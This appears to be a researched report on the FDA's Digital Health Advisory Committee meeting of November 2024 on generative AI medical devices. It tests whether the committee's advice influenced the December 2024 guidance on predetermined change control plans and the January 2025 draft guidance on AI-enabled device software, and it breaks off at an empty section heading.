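# The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee and the agency's AI device guidance, 2024–2025

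## The committee's role and its advice of November 2024

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital health technologies, including medical software, remote patient monitoring and artificial intelligence (AI). It first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and spent both days on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content resembling the data it learned from. Within seven weeks of the meeting, the FDA issued two guidance documents on AI in medical devices, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Judging how far the committee's advice shaped these three documents requires knowing what powers the committee had, what it advised and what the FDA already thought.

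### How a device reaches the US market

US law treats a product, including software, as a medical device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA's background paper for the committee's meeting, sets out how this law applies to generative AI. Some software, such as programs for hospital administration, falls outside the definition. Other software meets it but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it.

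The FDA assigns every device to one of three classes, with the lightest controls in Class I and the heaviest in Class III. Manufacturers can generally sell the lowest-risk devices without prior review. For the rest, they must send the FDA a marketing submission. A high-risk device needs premarket approval. A device of low to moderate risk can use the 510(k) route if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. If no comparable device exists, the manufacturer asks for a De Novo classification. The FDA can then create a new device type and attach special controls to it, such as a duty to monitor performance after sale.

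Generative AI fits this system badly. A program intended only to summarize a consultation may hallucinate, or produce false content in response to a prompt. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody made, it has gone beyond its intended use. Many generative products also rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company often builds and updates, so the device manufacturer may know little about the training data. The FDA thought a generative device would probably raise new safety questions even when an older device had the same intended use, which would make the new device ineligible for 510(k) clearance.

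Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told the committee that the agency had authorized 950 AI-enabled devices (devices with at least one software function that uses AI), none of which used generative AI, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). Hospitals and clinics were already using generative tools, however. One speaker had studied a system that drafts radiology findings and is used in a significant share of US practices, and another described software that drafts replies to patients at UC San Diego.

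### Guidance, and what an advisory committee may do

The FDA uses guidance documents to explain how it interprets its rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), these documents do not bind the public or the agency, but FDA staff may depart from them only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. When guidance is novel or deals with complex science, the FDA normally publishes a draft, invites and reviews comments, and then issues a final version. Only the final version takes effect. The same rule bars the agency from using less formal means to announce new regulatory expectations to a broad public, which helps explain why the background paper opens by stating that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

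Outsiders can influence guidance at several points. Before drafting, the FDA may seek early input, for example at a public meeting. Once it has a draft, it must take comments and may also present the draft to an advisory committee. The regulation had the same wording in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. Another rule on CustomsMobile lets the FDA close part of a meeting to discuss a draft if early disclosure would significantly impede what the agency plans to do. The FDA's *Agenda* (2024) for the November meeting lists no session, open or closed, to review the text of a guidance. The committee heard speakers and answered general questions.

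The committee also had no power to decide anything. Under the rule in eCFR's *Scope*, the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, may convene an advisory committee when he or she judges it to be in the public interest. The regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* leaves the Commissioner "sole discretion" over action and policy on whatever the committee considers. In practice, the agency generally follows its committees' recommendations, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024). Whether it has done so is much harder to check after two days of discussion about a whole technology than after a vote on a single product.

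### Members, questions and records

FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) describes the committee as "recently established" when it met. Robert Califf, then Commissioner, told members that the agency had created the committee because it saw great potential in digital health technologies and needed companies and hospitals to develop and use them responsibly. The committee was the FDA's first advisory committee for digital questions that cut across many types of device.

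The roster in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 1 Conference* (2024), the unedited transcript of the first day, lists fifteen members. Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired the committee. The four voting members were Jessica Jackson, a psychologist; Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist; Chevon Rariy, a physician and health executive; and Laura Stanley, a computer scientist. Eight temporary members had no vote. Most were university researchers, but two worked elsewhere in the federal government, Steven Posnack in the health department's technology office and Thomas Radman at the National Institutes of Health. Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic represented industry, and Melissa Clarkson of the University of Kentucky represented consumers.

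The voting rights turned out not to matter, since the agenda had no voting session and neither the summary nor the minutes records a vote. The FDA (2024) wrote the committee's questions, which covered premarket evaluation, risk management and postmarket monitoring, and often included sample answers. For example, it asked what a device description should contain and suggested stating whether a human is meant to be "in the loop", that is, to check or act on the output. The committee agreed with this suggestion and recommended disclosing the information.

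The FDA also wrote the main account of the committee's answers, the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). It usually reports that the committee "generally agreed" or "noted" something, without showing how many members held a view or how strongly. Bhatt approved the minutes in February 2025, but they repeat the summary's answers word for word, so they are not an independent check on it. The transcript is a better check, and it shows that several recommendations came from one or two people.

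### Premarket evaluation

The committee wanted manufacturers to describe a device's intended use in detail, including specific use cases and the place of care, and to state the human's role and the training that person needs. It also wanted the description to cover the size and type of the training and test data and the patients they came from. For the foundation model, the committee asked about limits on inputs and outputs, known failure modes, and whether the model is "locked" or continues to change. A standard data sheet or model card, a short structured description of a model and its data, could include some of this information. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics, had proposed the model card, and Pratik Shah of the University of California had described the form his laboratory fills in before accepting any product for research.

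On performance, the committee began with familiar measures. A diagnostic device should come with its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), broken down by population and setting where that matters. For generative devices it added:

- hallucination rates, and the rate and severity of other errors;
- estimates of uncertainty, and tests of whether the same input yields the same output;
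- stress tests and unusual cases.

Taxiarchis Botsis, who works on cancer informatics at Johns Hopkins, explained to his colleagues why the older measures fall short. An ordinary classifier choosing between A and B can only mistake one for the other, but a generative model may return an unexpected third label. Radman raised the problem of rare cases. If a device is said to recognize 108 cancers, its overall accuracy may be a poor measure of how well it recognizes the rarest ones.

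The committee also agreed that a marketing submission should include a plan for monitoring the device after sale, especially when little is known about its foundation model. Rariy had suggested such a plan.

Foundation models posed the greatest practical difficulty. Radman pointed out that the makers of the largest language models do not disclose their training data, and that small companies may need those models to compete at all. Apurv Soni of UMass Chan Medical School favored "nutrition labels" for models but warned against requiring information that a manufacturer cannot obtain. The advice that the FDA recorded is accordingly only that information about the foundation model's training data may be important, "to the extent possible". It does not address what the FDA should do when a manufacturer has no such information to disclose.

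### Risk management

Earlier devices mostly retrieved and analyzed information predictably. Generative devices work with probabilities and can sound human, and the committee feared that users would rely on them too much. It called for training clinicians but acknowledged that training alone cannot make a device safe. It also considered a trained human in the loop essential.

The best numbers on that last point came from Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice. Her group had experts review 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI drafts. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to either 1% or 0.5%; the FDA minutes give both figures. These results support review by radiologists, but they don't show that a hurried emergency doctor or a patient at home would catch the same mistakes.

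The committee also wanted hospitals to validate devices on their own patients, because performance varies from place to place. Califf had told the committee that morning that he did not believe any US health system could do this. The committee thought that manufacturers, the health systems that install the devices and the professionals who use them should share responsibility. Sonja Fulmer, deputy director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, reminded members that, of these groups, the agency regulates only the manufacturers.

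The same limit lay behind a sharp exchange about off-label use, or use for purposes the FDA has not authorized. Elkin worried that generative models can do far more than anyone has tested them for, and wanted the committee to consider banning off-label use or monitoring it closely. Maddox called dictating use "a fool's errand" and thought it improper for an agency that does not regulate the practice of medicine, according to the trade-press report *Generative AI* (Craven, 2024). As an alternative, he suggested that a training certificate might suit generative devices, similar to the manufacturer's course he had to complete before he could prescribe dofetilide, a risky heart drug.

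### Postmarket monitoring

The committee's advice on the second day began with drift, the gradual mismatch between a model's training data and the patients it is now used on. The committee recommended comparing each site's data with the training data to detect drift, and using automated audits to measure it, assess errors and identify corrections. It wanted manufacturers to track outcomes for each group of patients. It encouraged the FDA to build on existing tools, including change control plans, through which the agency authorizes device changes in advance. It also asked for ways to return performance data to community hospitals, for example through registries that collect results from many sites.

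Two speakers gave reasons to doubt that automation can handle this work. Dale Webster of Google told the committee that evaluating free text still takes human judgment, which makes monitoring at scale slow and expensive. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, defended comparing AI drafts with the reports that radiologists finally sign. Elkin objected that one clinician's correction is not always right, and that some uses need to be checked by several experts or against later patient outcomes.

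Posnack made a less familiar proposal, a "prescale" phase in which a device would run at limited scale under controlled conditions before going nationwide. Dreyer replied that some institutions already do something like this but that a structured version could help. The summary describes an "interim deployment phase" as something the committee discussed, not as a recommendation.

### Disagreement over how strict to be

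The strongest demand at the meeting came from Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, who wanted the FDA either to presume that some generative AI devices belong in Class III or to create new, more rigorous routes to approval. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego also questioned whether the 510(k) route was adequate for AI, and proposed giving the FDA more authority over devices after they are sold.

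Maddox worried about the opposite danger, that heavier monitoring obligations could leave small and rural hospitals without the technology because they often lack the necessary data systems. Elkin answered that regional exchanges of health records and federal data projects could take over some of the monitoring. Clarkson, whose father had received inadequate care in a rural hospital, argued that even imperfect AI could help such hospitals decide when to transfer a patient.

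These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Class III status concerns what a manufacturer must prove before sale, while Maddox was talking about work that falls on hospitals afterwards. A regulator could demand more proof from manufacturers without adding to hospitals' work. The harder conflict was over the standard of proof. Radman asked whether a generative device that is only as accurate as an older one should count as equivalent, given its added risks. Miller thought the existing risk-based framework was adequate, and warned that if the FDA were too rigid, people would use generative tools anyway, with worse results. On the second day she cautioned against conflicting requirements, according to Craven (2024) in *Generative AI*. The committee settled on evidence in proportion to risk, which was already FDA policy, and the summary contains no recommendation on Steinbrook's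 presumption.

### Four tests of influence

Much of this advice was widely shared. Public Citizen, the American Medical Association and the FDA itself all wanted transparency and monitoring, so finding those words in a later FDA document is very weak evidence that the committee influenced it. Four tests help to distinguish the committee's influence from simple agreement.

- Timing: was there time for the advice to matter? FDA staff heard it in person and had a summary almost at once, but the docket, the public file of written comments on the meeting, stayed open until 21 January 2025, after both guidance documents had appeared. Enough time makes influence possible and no more.
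- Acknowledgement: does the document mention the committee, its meeting or the docket? A mention shows that the authors had the meeting in mind, though not that they changed anything because of it. Silence is weak evidence too, because the rules on what a guidance must contain do not require the FDA to credit its advisers.
- Distinctive content: does the document contain something specific to the committee's advice? A limited first deployment would be a better sign than a general call for monitoring. Even then the idea may have reached the FDA through someone else, as registries could have done through the radiologists who promoted them at the meeting.
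- Earlier origin: did the idea exist at the FDA before 20 November 2024? The background paper already discussed monitoring after sale, information about foundation models and the human in the loop. Where the FDA held an idea first, the committee may have strengthened the case for it but cannot have been its source.

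## The December 2024 final guidance on planned changes to AI devices

On 4 December 2024, less than two weeks after the committee's meeting, the FDA issued a final guidance on change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The committee had just spoken well of such plans, but the FDA had been working on the idea since 2019.

### How a change control plan works

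A manufacturer that changes a device already on sale must generally send the FDA a new marketing submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, because developers improve models by retraining them on new data and may want to do so often. A change control plan avoids the repeated submissions. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in one marketing submission, and if the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Plans are optional, and they have three parts:

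- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether all copies will change in the same way or adapt to each hospital.
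- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Developers must have no access to the test data during retraining, and the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for reasons it cannot resolve, it records the failure and does not release the change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers how one change affects another and what all of them add up to.

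One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity may drop no more than a fixed margin below the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detected 90% of episodes and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show statistically that the new model's sensitivity is at least 88%. A measured sensitivity of 89% might pass in a large test but fail in a small one, where chance could hide a bigger drop.

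The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version, three updates that each lost 1.5 points of sensitivity could all pass, even though sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85.5% in total.

If the retrained model meets the limits, the manufacturer updates the labeling, informs users and documents the change in its own records. But if the model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must file a new marketing submission to add prediction to the device's stated uses. This applies even if the model is no worse at its original task, because the plan did not list prediction or explain how to test it.

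A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the "correct answers" used to check the model) from the one in its protocol. That change also needs a new submission. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

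These rules are hardest to apply to models that keep learning while in use. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the market when the guidance came out were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt over time. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (14 January 2025), FDA scientist Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance covers continuously learning devices. But the law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) that manufacturers must still verify and validate the entire device for every change, which is a serious obstacle if the device changes constantly.

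### From the 2019 proposal to the final text

The FDA first described change control plans in an April 2019 discussion paper, which included 18 questions for the public. In its January 2021 action plan, the agency promised to develop the approach further.

Congress then gave the idea a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section applies to all types of device and did not need FDA guidance to take effect. It allows the FDA to set requirements for labeling, for performance, and for notification if a device does not work as intended. If a competitor seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version from before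 any changes under that plan.

The FDA published its draft guidance for AI devices on 3 April 2023. In August 2024 it issued a separate draft that extended change control plans to all devices. The final AI guidance followed in December. King & Spalding called it "largely consistent" with the 2023 draft, as did Ropes & Gray in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

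Jessica Paulsen, the FDA official who had spoken to the committee, explained the revisions at the January webinar. She said that most comments on the draft had asked for clarification and that the FDA made its changes in response. The table lists the main requests alongside the changes, based on her account and on King & Spalding's comparison of the two texts.

| Subject | What commenters asked for | What the FDA changed |
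|---|---|---|
| Combination products (devices paired with a drug or biological product) | Whether the guidance applies to them | Added a recommendation and a worked example |
| Data | The meaning of training, tuning and test data | Clarified the terms and stated that test data should generally come from different sites |
| Submissions | Which types can establish or alter a plan | Listed the suitable types for each route to market |
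| Permitted changes | More types of change | Dropped a clear ban on changing the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) |
| Labeling | What to tell users and the public | Recommended disclosing the plan and describing each change made |
| Postmarket monitoring | How to carry it out under a plan | Added questions on how often to check the device, what to tell users and whether an update can be reversed |

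Some changes had other sources. The FDA replaced "machine learning" with "AI" throughout and took its new definitions from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. King & Spalding found that the wording of a new section on tracking a plan's versions came directly from the August 2024 draft, and that the section on altering a plan was identical in the two documents. The text of both sections therefore existed three months before the committee met.

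### Applying the four tests

The FDA had almost no time to act on the committee's advice. The meeting ended on Thursday 21 November, and the Federal Register notice announcing the guidance, of the same title, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), is dated Monday 25 November, only one full working day later. By then the FDA could already list its revisions, including those on monitoring after sale. The guidance came out on 3 December, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, so staff had at most twelve days to change the text. Four parts of the agency issued it jointly, which makes a late rewrite unlikely.

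The FDA did not mention the committee, its meeting or its docket in the notice or the guidance. In the notice, it credited the statute, public comments on the draft and "various interactions with interested parties". That last phrase could include the November meeting, but it could just as well refer to years of workshops and meetings with companies.

The guidance does not mention the Digital Health Advisory Committee. Such an omission would normally mean little, but this one means slightly more because the FDA did name another panel, the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, which had discussed AI devices in October 2020. However, the guidance's history stops at December 2022, before the draft came out, so the FDA may not have updated it.

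The guidance never mentions generative AI and contains nothing on hallucination, foundation models or a limited first deployment. At the webinar, nearly eight weeks after the committee's meeting, FDA staff member Amir Khan confirmed that the guidance applies to generative AI devices but has no recommendations specific to them. He advised manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

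The guidance comes closest to the committee's advice on monitoring. The committee wanted manufacturers to look for drift and to track results for different groups of patients. The FDA names drift in the guidance as a possible trigger for retraining and asks how manufacturers will detect changes in performance among subgroups. These are standard concerns with any model that learns from data, though, and Paulsen attributed the revisions on monitoring to comments in the draft's own docket. The FDA meeting notice shows that the committee's meeting had a separate docket.

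The clearest finding is that the idea of change control plans came to the committee from the FDA, as the meeting record shows. According to the FDA minutes, Paulsen presented the plans on the second day, in a talk about managing changes to generative AI devices. Later, Apurv Soni asked how software companies, device manufacturers and clinicians should share responsibility, and Sonja Fulmer offered change control plans as one example of a control the FDA could use.

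The committee answered the FDA's question about monitoring only after that, and called change control plans "a useful framework for monitoring devices locally and across multiple sites". FDA officials had described the plans to the members the same day.

The committee saw a slightly different purpose for change control plans. A plan mainly authorizes changes, and monitoring is one element of its protocol, but the committee was interested in plans as a way to monitor devices across many hospitals. If the FDA had adopted this suggestion, that would be some evidence of the committee's influence. In the December guidance, however, monitoring still serves to check the changes made under a plan.

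### Preparation and late edits

The best argument that the meeting influenced the guidance rests on the FDA's preparation for it, not on the committee's advice. Before the meeting, FDA staff had to write a background paper, questions and talks about generative AI, and some of the same people worked on the guidance. Thinking about generative devices could have led them to widen the guidance's scope from machine learning to AI, or to add more on monitoring. Someone could also have added a sentence after listening to the committee.

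The text of the guidance gives little support to any of this. Generative models are a product of machine learning, so the FDA did not need the broader term to include them, and the executive order gave it a reason for the change. The guidance also never mentions generative AI, as one would expect it to if preparing for the meeting had influenced it. Even if preparation did have some effect, that effect would have come from the FDA's own work, since the committee had not yet said anything.

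A late edit prompted by the committee is harder to rule out, because only dated internal drafts could show whether anyone made one. Any such edit would have to be small, and every passage in the final text can be explained without the committee's influence.

### The reissue of August 2025

The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a document with the same main elements as the December version: what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it under each route to market, what the labeling should cover, a flowchart and example scenarios. The FDA's web page for the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), does not mention the committee or give a reason for the reissue. The page is only a short summary,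 so the revised text itself may or may not cite the committee.

The FDA had other reasons to revise the document. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the source of the document's definitions of AI, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. In the August 2024 draft, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduced in *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024), the agency had also warned that it might make minor updates to the AI guidance once it finalized the guidance for all devices, to keep the two consistent. Even if the FDA did add a citation to the committee in August 2025, the addition would reveal little about how the agency had written the December 2024 text.

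## The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

A month after finalizing its guidance on planned changes, the FDA proposed a much broader one. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025) covers everything a manufacturer should put in a marketing submission for an AI-enabled device. The 67-page draft is dated 7 January, but the agency released it on 6 January, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

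### What the FDA wants in a marketing submission

The submission begins with a description of the device. The manufacturer states that the device uses AI and describes its inputs and outputs, who will use it and where, what training users need, and how much of their current work it automates. If users can change settings, such as the threshold for an alert, the manufacturer explains who may change them and how this could affect decisions. The manufacturer also shows the FDA the user interface, for example in screenshots, sample reports or a video.

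The labeling describes the model's training data, test performance and limitations for users. When a model suggests a rare form of a disease, for instance, a doctor may need to know if the training data included few patients with that form. Installation instructions should also cover differences in how the hospital and the manufacturer define their data. Both may record "sex", but one may mean sex at birth and the other what the patient reports.

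In its recommendations on risk assessment, the FDA pays particular attention to information that users lack or misunderstand. Manufacturers should consider everyone who handles the device, from the technician who installs it to the patient who reads its output. Telling users about a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Tools meant to explain a model's reasoning can also mislead people, so manufacturers should test them.

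### Data, models and testing

The manufacturer should report where its data came from, how clinicians labeled them and how it kept the test data away from the developers. Models can learn from accidental clues. If photographs of melanomas tend to include a ruler, a model may learn to recognize the ruler, and it will still look accurate if the test photographs follow the same pattern. As in the December guidance, test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA says at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

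The model description should be detailed enough for a competent AI specialist to build an equivalent model. If the manufacturer started with a pre-trained model, it should specify the data used for pre-training and how it obtained the model.

How to test a device depends on its role. For some devices, the manufacturer would mainly check whether the model's output matches the correct answer. For a device that helps doctors read scans, the manufacturer would usually compare doctors' performance with and without it. Results should include breakdowns by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group.

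The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs. It describes two hypothetical phone apps for detecting a skin disease that use the same diagnostic model but reject different numbers of photographs. The stricter app may look more accurate only because it avoids difficult cases. For example, it might judge 800 of 1,000 photographs and get 760 right (95%), while the other judges 950 and gets 855 right (90%). If every rejected photograph counts as a failure, the stricter app scores 76% and the other 85.5%. The FDA recommends this kind of worst-case analysis.

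### Monitoring, cybersecurity and the public summary

Manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, but they do not always have to send it to the FDA. The agency generally does not require a plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device call for it. It may make monitoring a special control for a De Novo device or a condition of premarket approval. If a manufacturer relies on monitoring to control a risk, the FDA wants to see the plan. The plan could cover changes in patients, input data and users' behavior, as well as how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users.

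The draft guidance recommends that manufacturers' cybersecurity work consider attacks aimed at the model itself, such as inserting false records into the training data or altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. At a minimum, manufacturers should test the device with malformed inputs and have testers try to break into it.

The public summary should describe the type of model, its data, the uncertainty of its results and any plans for updating it. The FDA suggests presenting this information in an optional model card and provides a completed example for fictional software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X".

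The fictional manufacturer tested the software on 25,000 patients from five health systems and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the software would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136, so about 55% of its positive results would be correct.

Some subgroups in the same example are too small to give precise results. Sensitivity is 81.6% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but they make up only 1.3% of the sample, or about 325 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, the estimate would rest on 65 patients, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 72% to 91%. The study's goal was for the lower bound of the interval for all patients to exceed 75%, so a lower bound of 72% would not show that the software met that standard in this group. The FDA asks for confidence intervals on every result but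 expects a sample large enough for a firm conclusion about a subgroup only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

### Generative AI in the draft

The draft covers any device software that uses a model to produce "an inference or prediction" from new data. That includes generative devices, although the draft never mentions generative AI, hallucination or foundation models. Its examples of model types include transformers, the design behind most large language models.

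Many of the tests the draft guidance describes suit outputs that a tester can compare with a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, a score or a measurement. They are harder to apply to a report drafted by a device, which can be wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand.

The omission may reflect the FDA's limited experience with generative devices, none of which it had authorized by the time of the committee's meeting. In the Federal Register notice of the same title, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA bases the recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices and on current regulatory science. However, it also asks the public whether the recommended documentation is adequate for devices that use "emerging technology, such as generative AI".

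### Comparison with the committee's advice

The table compares the draft with the advice in the FDA's summary of the meeting. The last column draws on the FDA's background paper and discussion questions, and on its earlier principles on good machine learning practice, which the draft quotes.

| Subject | Committee's advice | January 2025 draft | FDA before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | State whether a human is in the loop and what training that person needs | Included: users' training, their part in decisions and the degree of automation | Already in the questions and the principles |
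| Model card | Could be a helpful format | Included as an option, with a completed example | Not in the questions, but the example rests on user research |
| Performance by group | Report results for different populations and settings | Included in detail | Bias and differences between sites already raised |
| Repeatability and uncertainty | Measure both | Included where feasible and appropriate | Variable outputs already raised |
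| Hallucination rates | Report them before sale | Absent | Hallucination described as a risk; question on types of error |
| Foundation models | Describe limits, failure modes and, where possible, training data | Not named; data and origin requested for pre-trained models | Lack of information already raised |
| Monitoring plan | Include a proposal in the submission | Included, but often voluntary | Possible need for plans already raised |
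| Limited first deployment | Discussed as an interim phase | No general recommendation; one-month trial at each site in the example | Not in the questions |
| Marking AI output | Consider a label on the output, or watermarks | Labeling states that the device uses AI; watermarks serve only to prove ownership of a model | Question on what users need to know |
| Returning performance data to hospitals | Use registries or nonprofit bodies | No general recommendation; shared reports in the example | "Feedback mechanisms" mentioned in the questions |

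The draft guidance and the committee's advice agree most closely on points that apply to almost any AI device, many of which the FDA had raised itself. The draft omits most of what the committee said specifically about generative AI. If the committee's advice had shaped the draft, one would expect the closest agreement to be on generative AI.

The passage on pre-trained models applies to foundation models, but the FDA probably did not write it in response to the committee. The committee had asked for details of the training data only "to the extent possible", whereas the FDA tells manufacturers to specify the data and does not address what to do if information is missing.

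The model card is a weaker match than it appears, because FDA staff had probably begun work on it before the meeting. The agency published its example less than seven weeks after the meeting, and says it designed the example using research on what non-technical readers find useful. Staff would have struggled to plan and carry out that research and write a detailed example in that time.

The one-month trial in the Disease X example is the closest match to a distinctive idea from the committee. It resembles the "prescale" phase that Steven Posnack proposed at the meeting. A hospital first runs the software on some of its patients for a month, which reveals problems with the hospital's computer systems and shows how well the software works locally before it is used for everyone.

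Both arrangements limit early exposure, but Posnack's phase would come between FDA review and national use. In the example, hundreds of hospitals could begin their own trials on the same day, and a hospital could supply historical data instead of running one. Some hospitals already ran similar trials, so FDA staff could have taken the idea from them. The fictional software's release date is December 2023, so staff may have written the example long before the meeting, although an invented date is weak evidence.

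The same doubt applies to the shared reports. In the example, every hospital can see anonymized accounts of the software's successes and failures elsewhere, which is similar to what the committee wanted when it asked for performance data to be returned to community hospitals. But these reports cover only one manufacturer's product, and the committee had in mind registries or nonprofit bodies.

### Timing and acknowledgement

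The FDA had planned to publish the draft before the committee met. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) reports that the draft was on the agency's "A list" of top-priority guidance for fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. The FDA missed that deadline and moved the draft to the 2025 list. The decision to write the guidance therefore cannot have come from the committee. But the list does not show how much of the text existed by September, and the delay gave staff a chance to use what they heard at the November meeting.

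The notice is dated 27 December 2024, 36 days after the meeting ended. That is three times the gap between the meeting and the December guidance. The FDA had enough time to add a paragraph, an example or a question for the public, but little time to rethink a 67-page document that three of its centers issued together.

Written comments on the meeting had even less chance to influence the draft. The FDA opened docket FDA-2024-N-3924 for them in its *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2024) and accepted comments until 21 January 2025, two weeks after the draft's official date, so only early comments could have reached the staff in time. Comments on the draft itself went to a separate docket, FDA-2024-D-4488, and were due by 7 April 2025 for the FDA to consider them before starting on the final version.

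Neither the draft nor its notice mentions the committee or the November meeting. In the draft, the FDA cites the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee's meeting on AI, an October 2021 public workshop on transparency, and its own principles on machine learning and transparency, some of which it presents as recent efforts to support oversight across the total product life cycle. The Digital Health Advisory Committee had just spent two days on that subject and would have fit the list, but staff may have finished the introduction before November.

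The FDA press release does not name the committee either. In it, Troy Tazbaz, director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, says the draft "shares learnings from authorized AI-enabled devices". Tazbaz had addressed the committee on its first day, so he knew of its work.

### The case for influence

People at the meeting could have brought the committee's advice into the draft even if its text shows no sign of it. Sonja Fulmer, Tazbaz's deputy, took part in the meeting, so she knew what members had said without waiting for the minutes. She is also a named contact for both the December guidance and the January draft.

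This shows that the committee could have influenced the draft guidance through Fulmer, but not that it did. A contact person answers questions about a document but may not have written it. Fulmer also knew the FDA's own views on generative AI, so even if she added a passage after the meeting, it might not have come from the committee.

The request for comment on generative AI is the part most likely to have been changed late. A notice is much shorter than the guidance it announces, and staff can add a question to it without revising the main text. The committee had just asked for hallucination rates and information about foundation models, and the staff's draft included neither. Asking the public whether the documentation was adequate would have been a quick way to acknowledge these gaps without delaying publication again.

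The FDA also had its own reason to ask the question. Its background paper had already said that some new uses of generative AI would require new kinds of evidence. Staff who knew this, and knew that the draft was based on other devices, could have written the same question in the summer of 2024. The wording doesn't show which explanation is right, because it mentions generative AI only as an example of emerging technology and includes none of the committee's specific proposals. If a version of the notice from before 20 November already contained the question, that would show that the FDA wrote it without prompting from the committee.

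### Status of the draft

The FDA had not finalized the guidance by July 2026, when its web page for *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". There is no sign that the FDA issued a final version between then and December 2026, though it may have. There is therefore no known final text to check for a mention of the committee.

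Any final version will have to update the draft's references to quality rules that the FDA was due to replace on 2 February 2026. The agency promised to make this change once the new rules took effect. The FDA could also use a final version to address generative AI, but in August 2026 it took up that subject in a separate discussion paper, which The ASCO Post covered.

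## FDA statements on generative AI, from the 2024 meeting to the 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's two guidance documents largely left out generative AI, although officials had told the committee that its advice on the subject would matter. According to the FDA transcript, Commissioner Robert Califf said on 20 November 2024 that the agency was seeking members' input "to help inform the FDA's thinking". Troy Tazbaz, director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence, was confident that the ideas shared at the meeting would shape the FDA's approach. Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device center, wanted to have the conversation then rather than five years later.

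These remarks are weak evidence that the advice had any effect. The officials spoke before the committee had given any advice, so they could not have been endorsing a particular recommendation. They named no document that would use the advice and no date for acting on it, and hosts usually tell invited experts that their views count. Even officials who meant what they said may leave before acting on the advice. By August 2026, only Tarver still held the post she had at the meeting. An FDA press release shows that Kyle Diamantas was by then acting commissioner and Rick Abramson led the Digital Health Center of Excellence.

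### Aldo Badano's talk on evaluation methods

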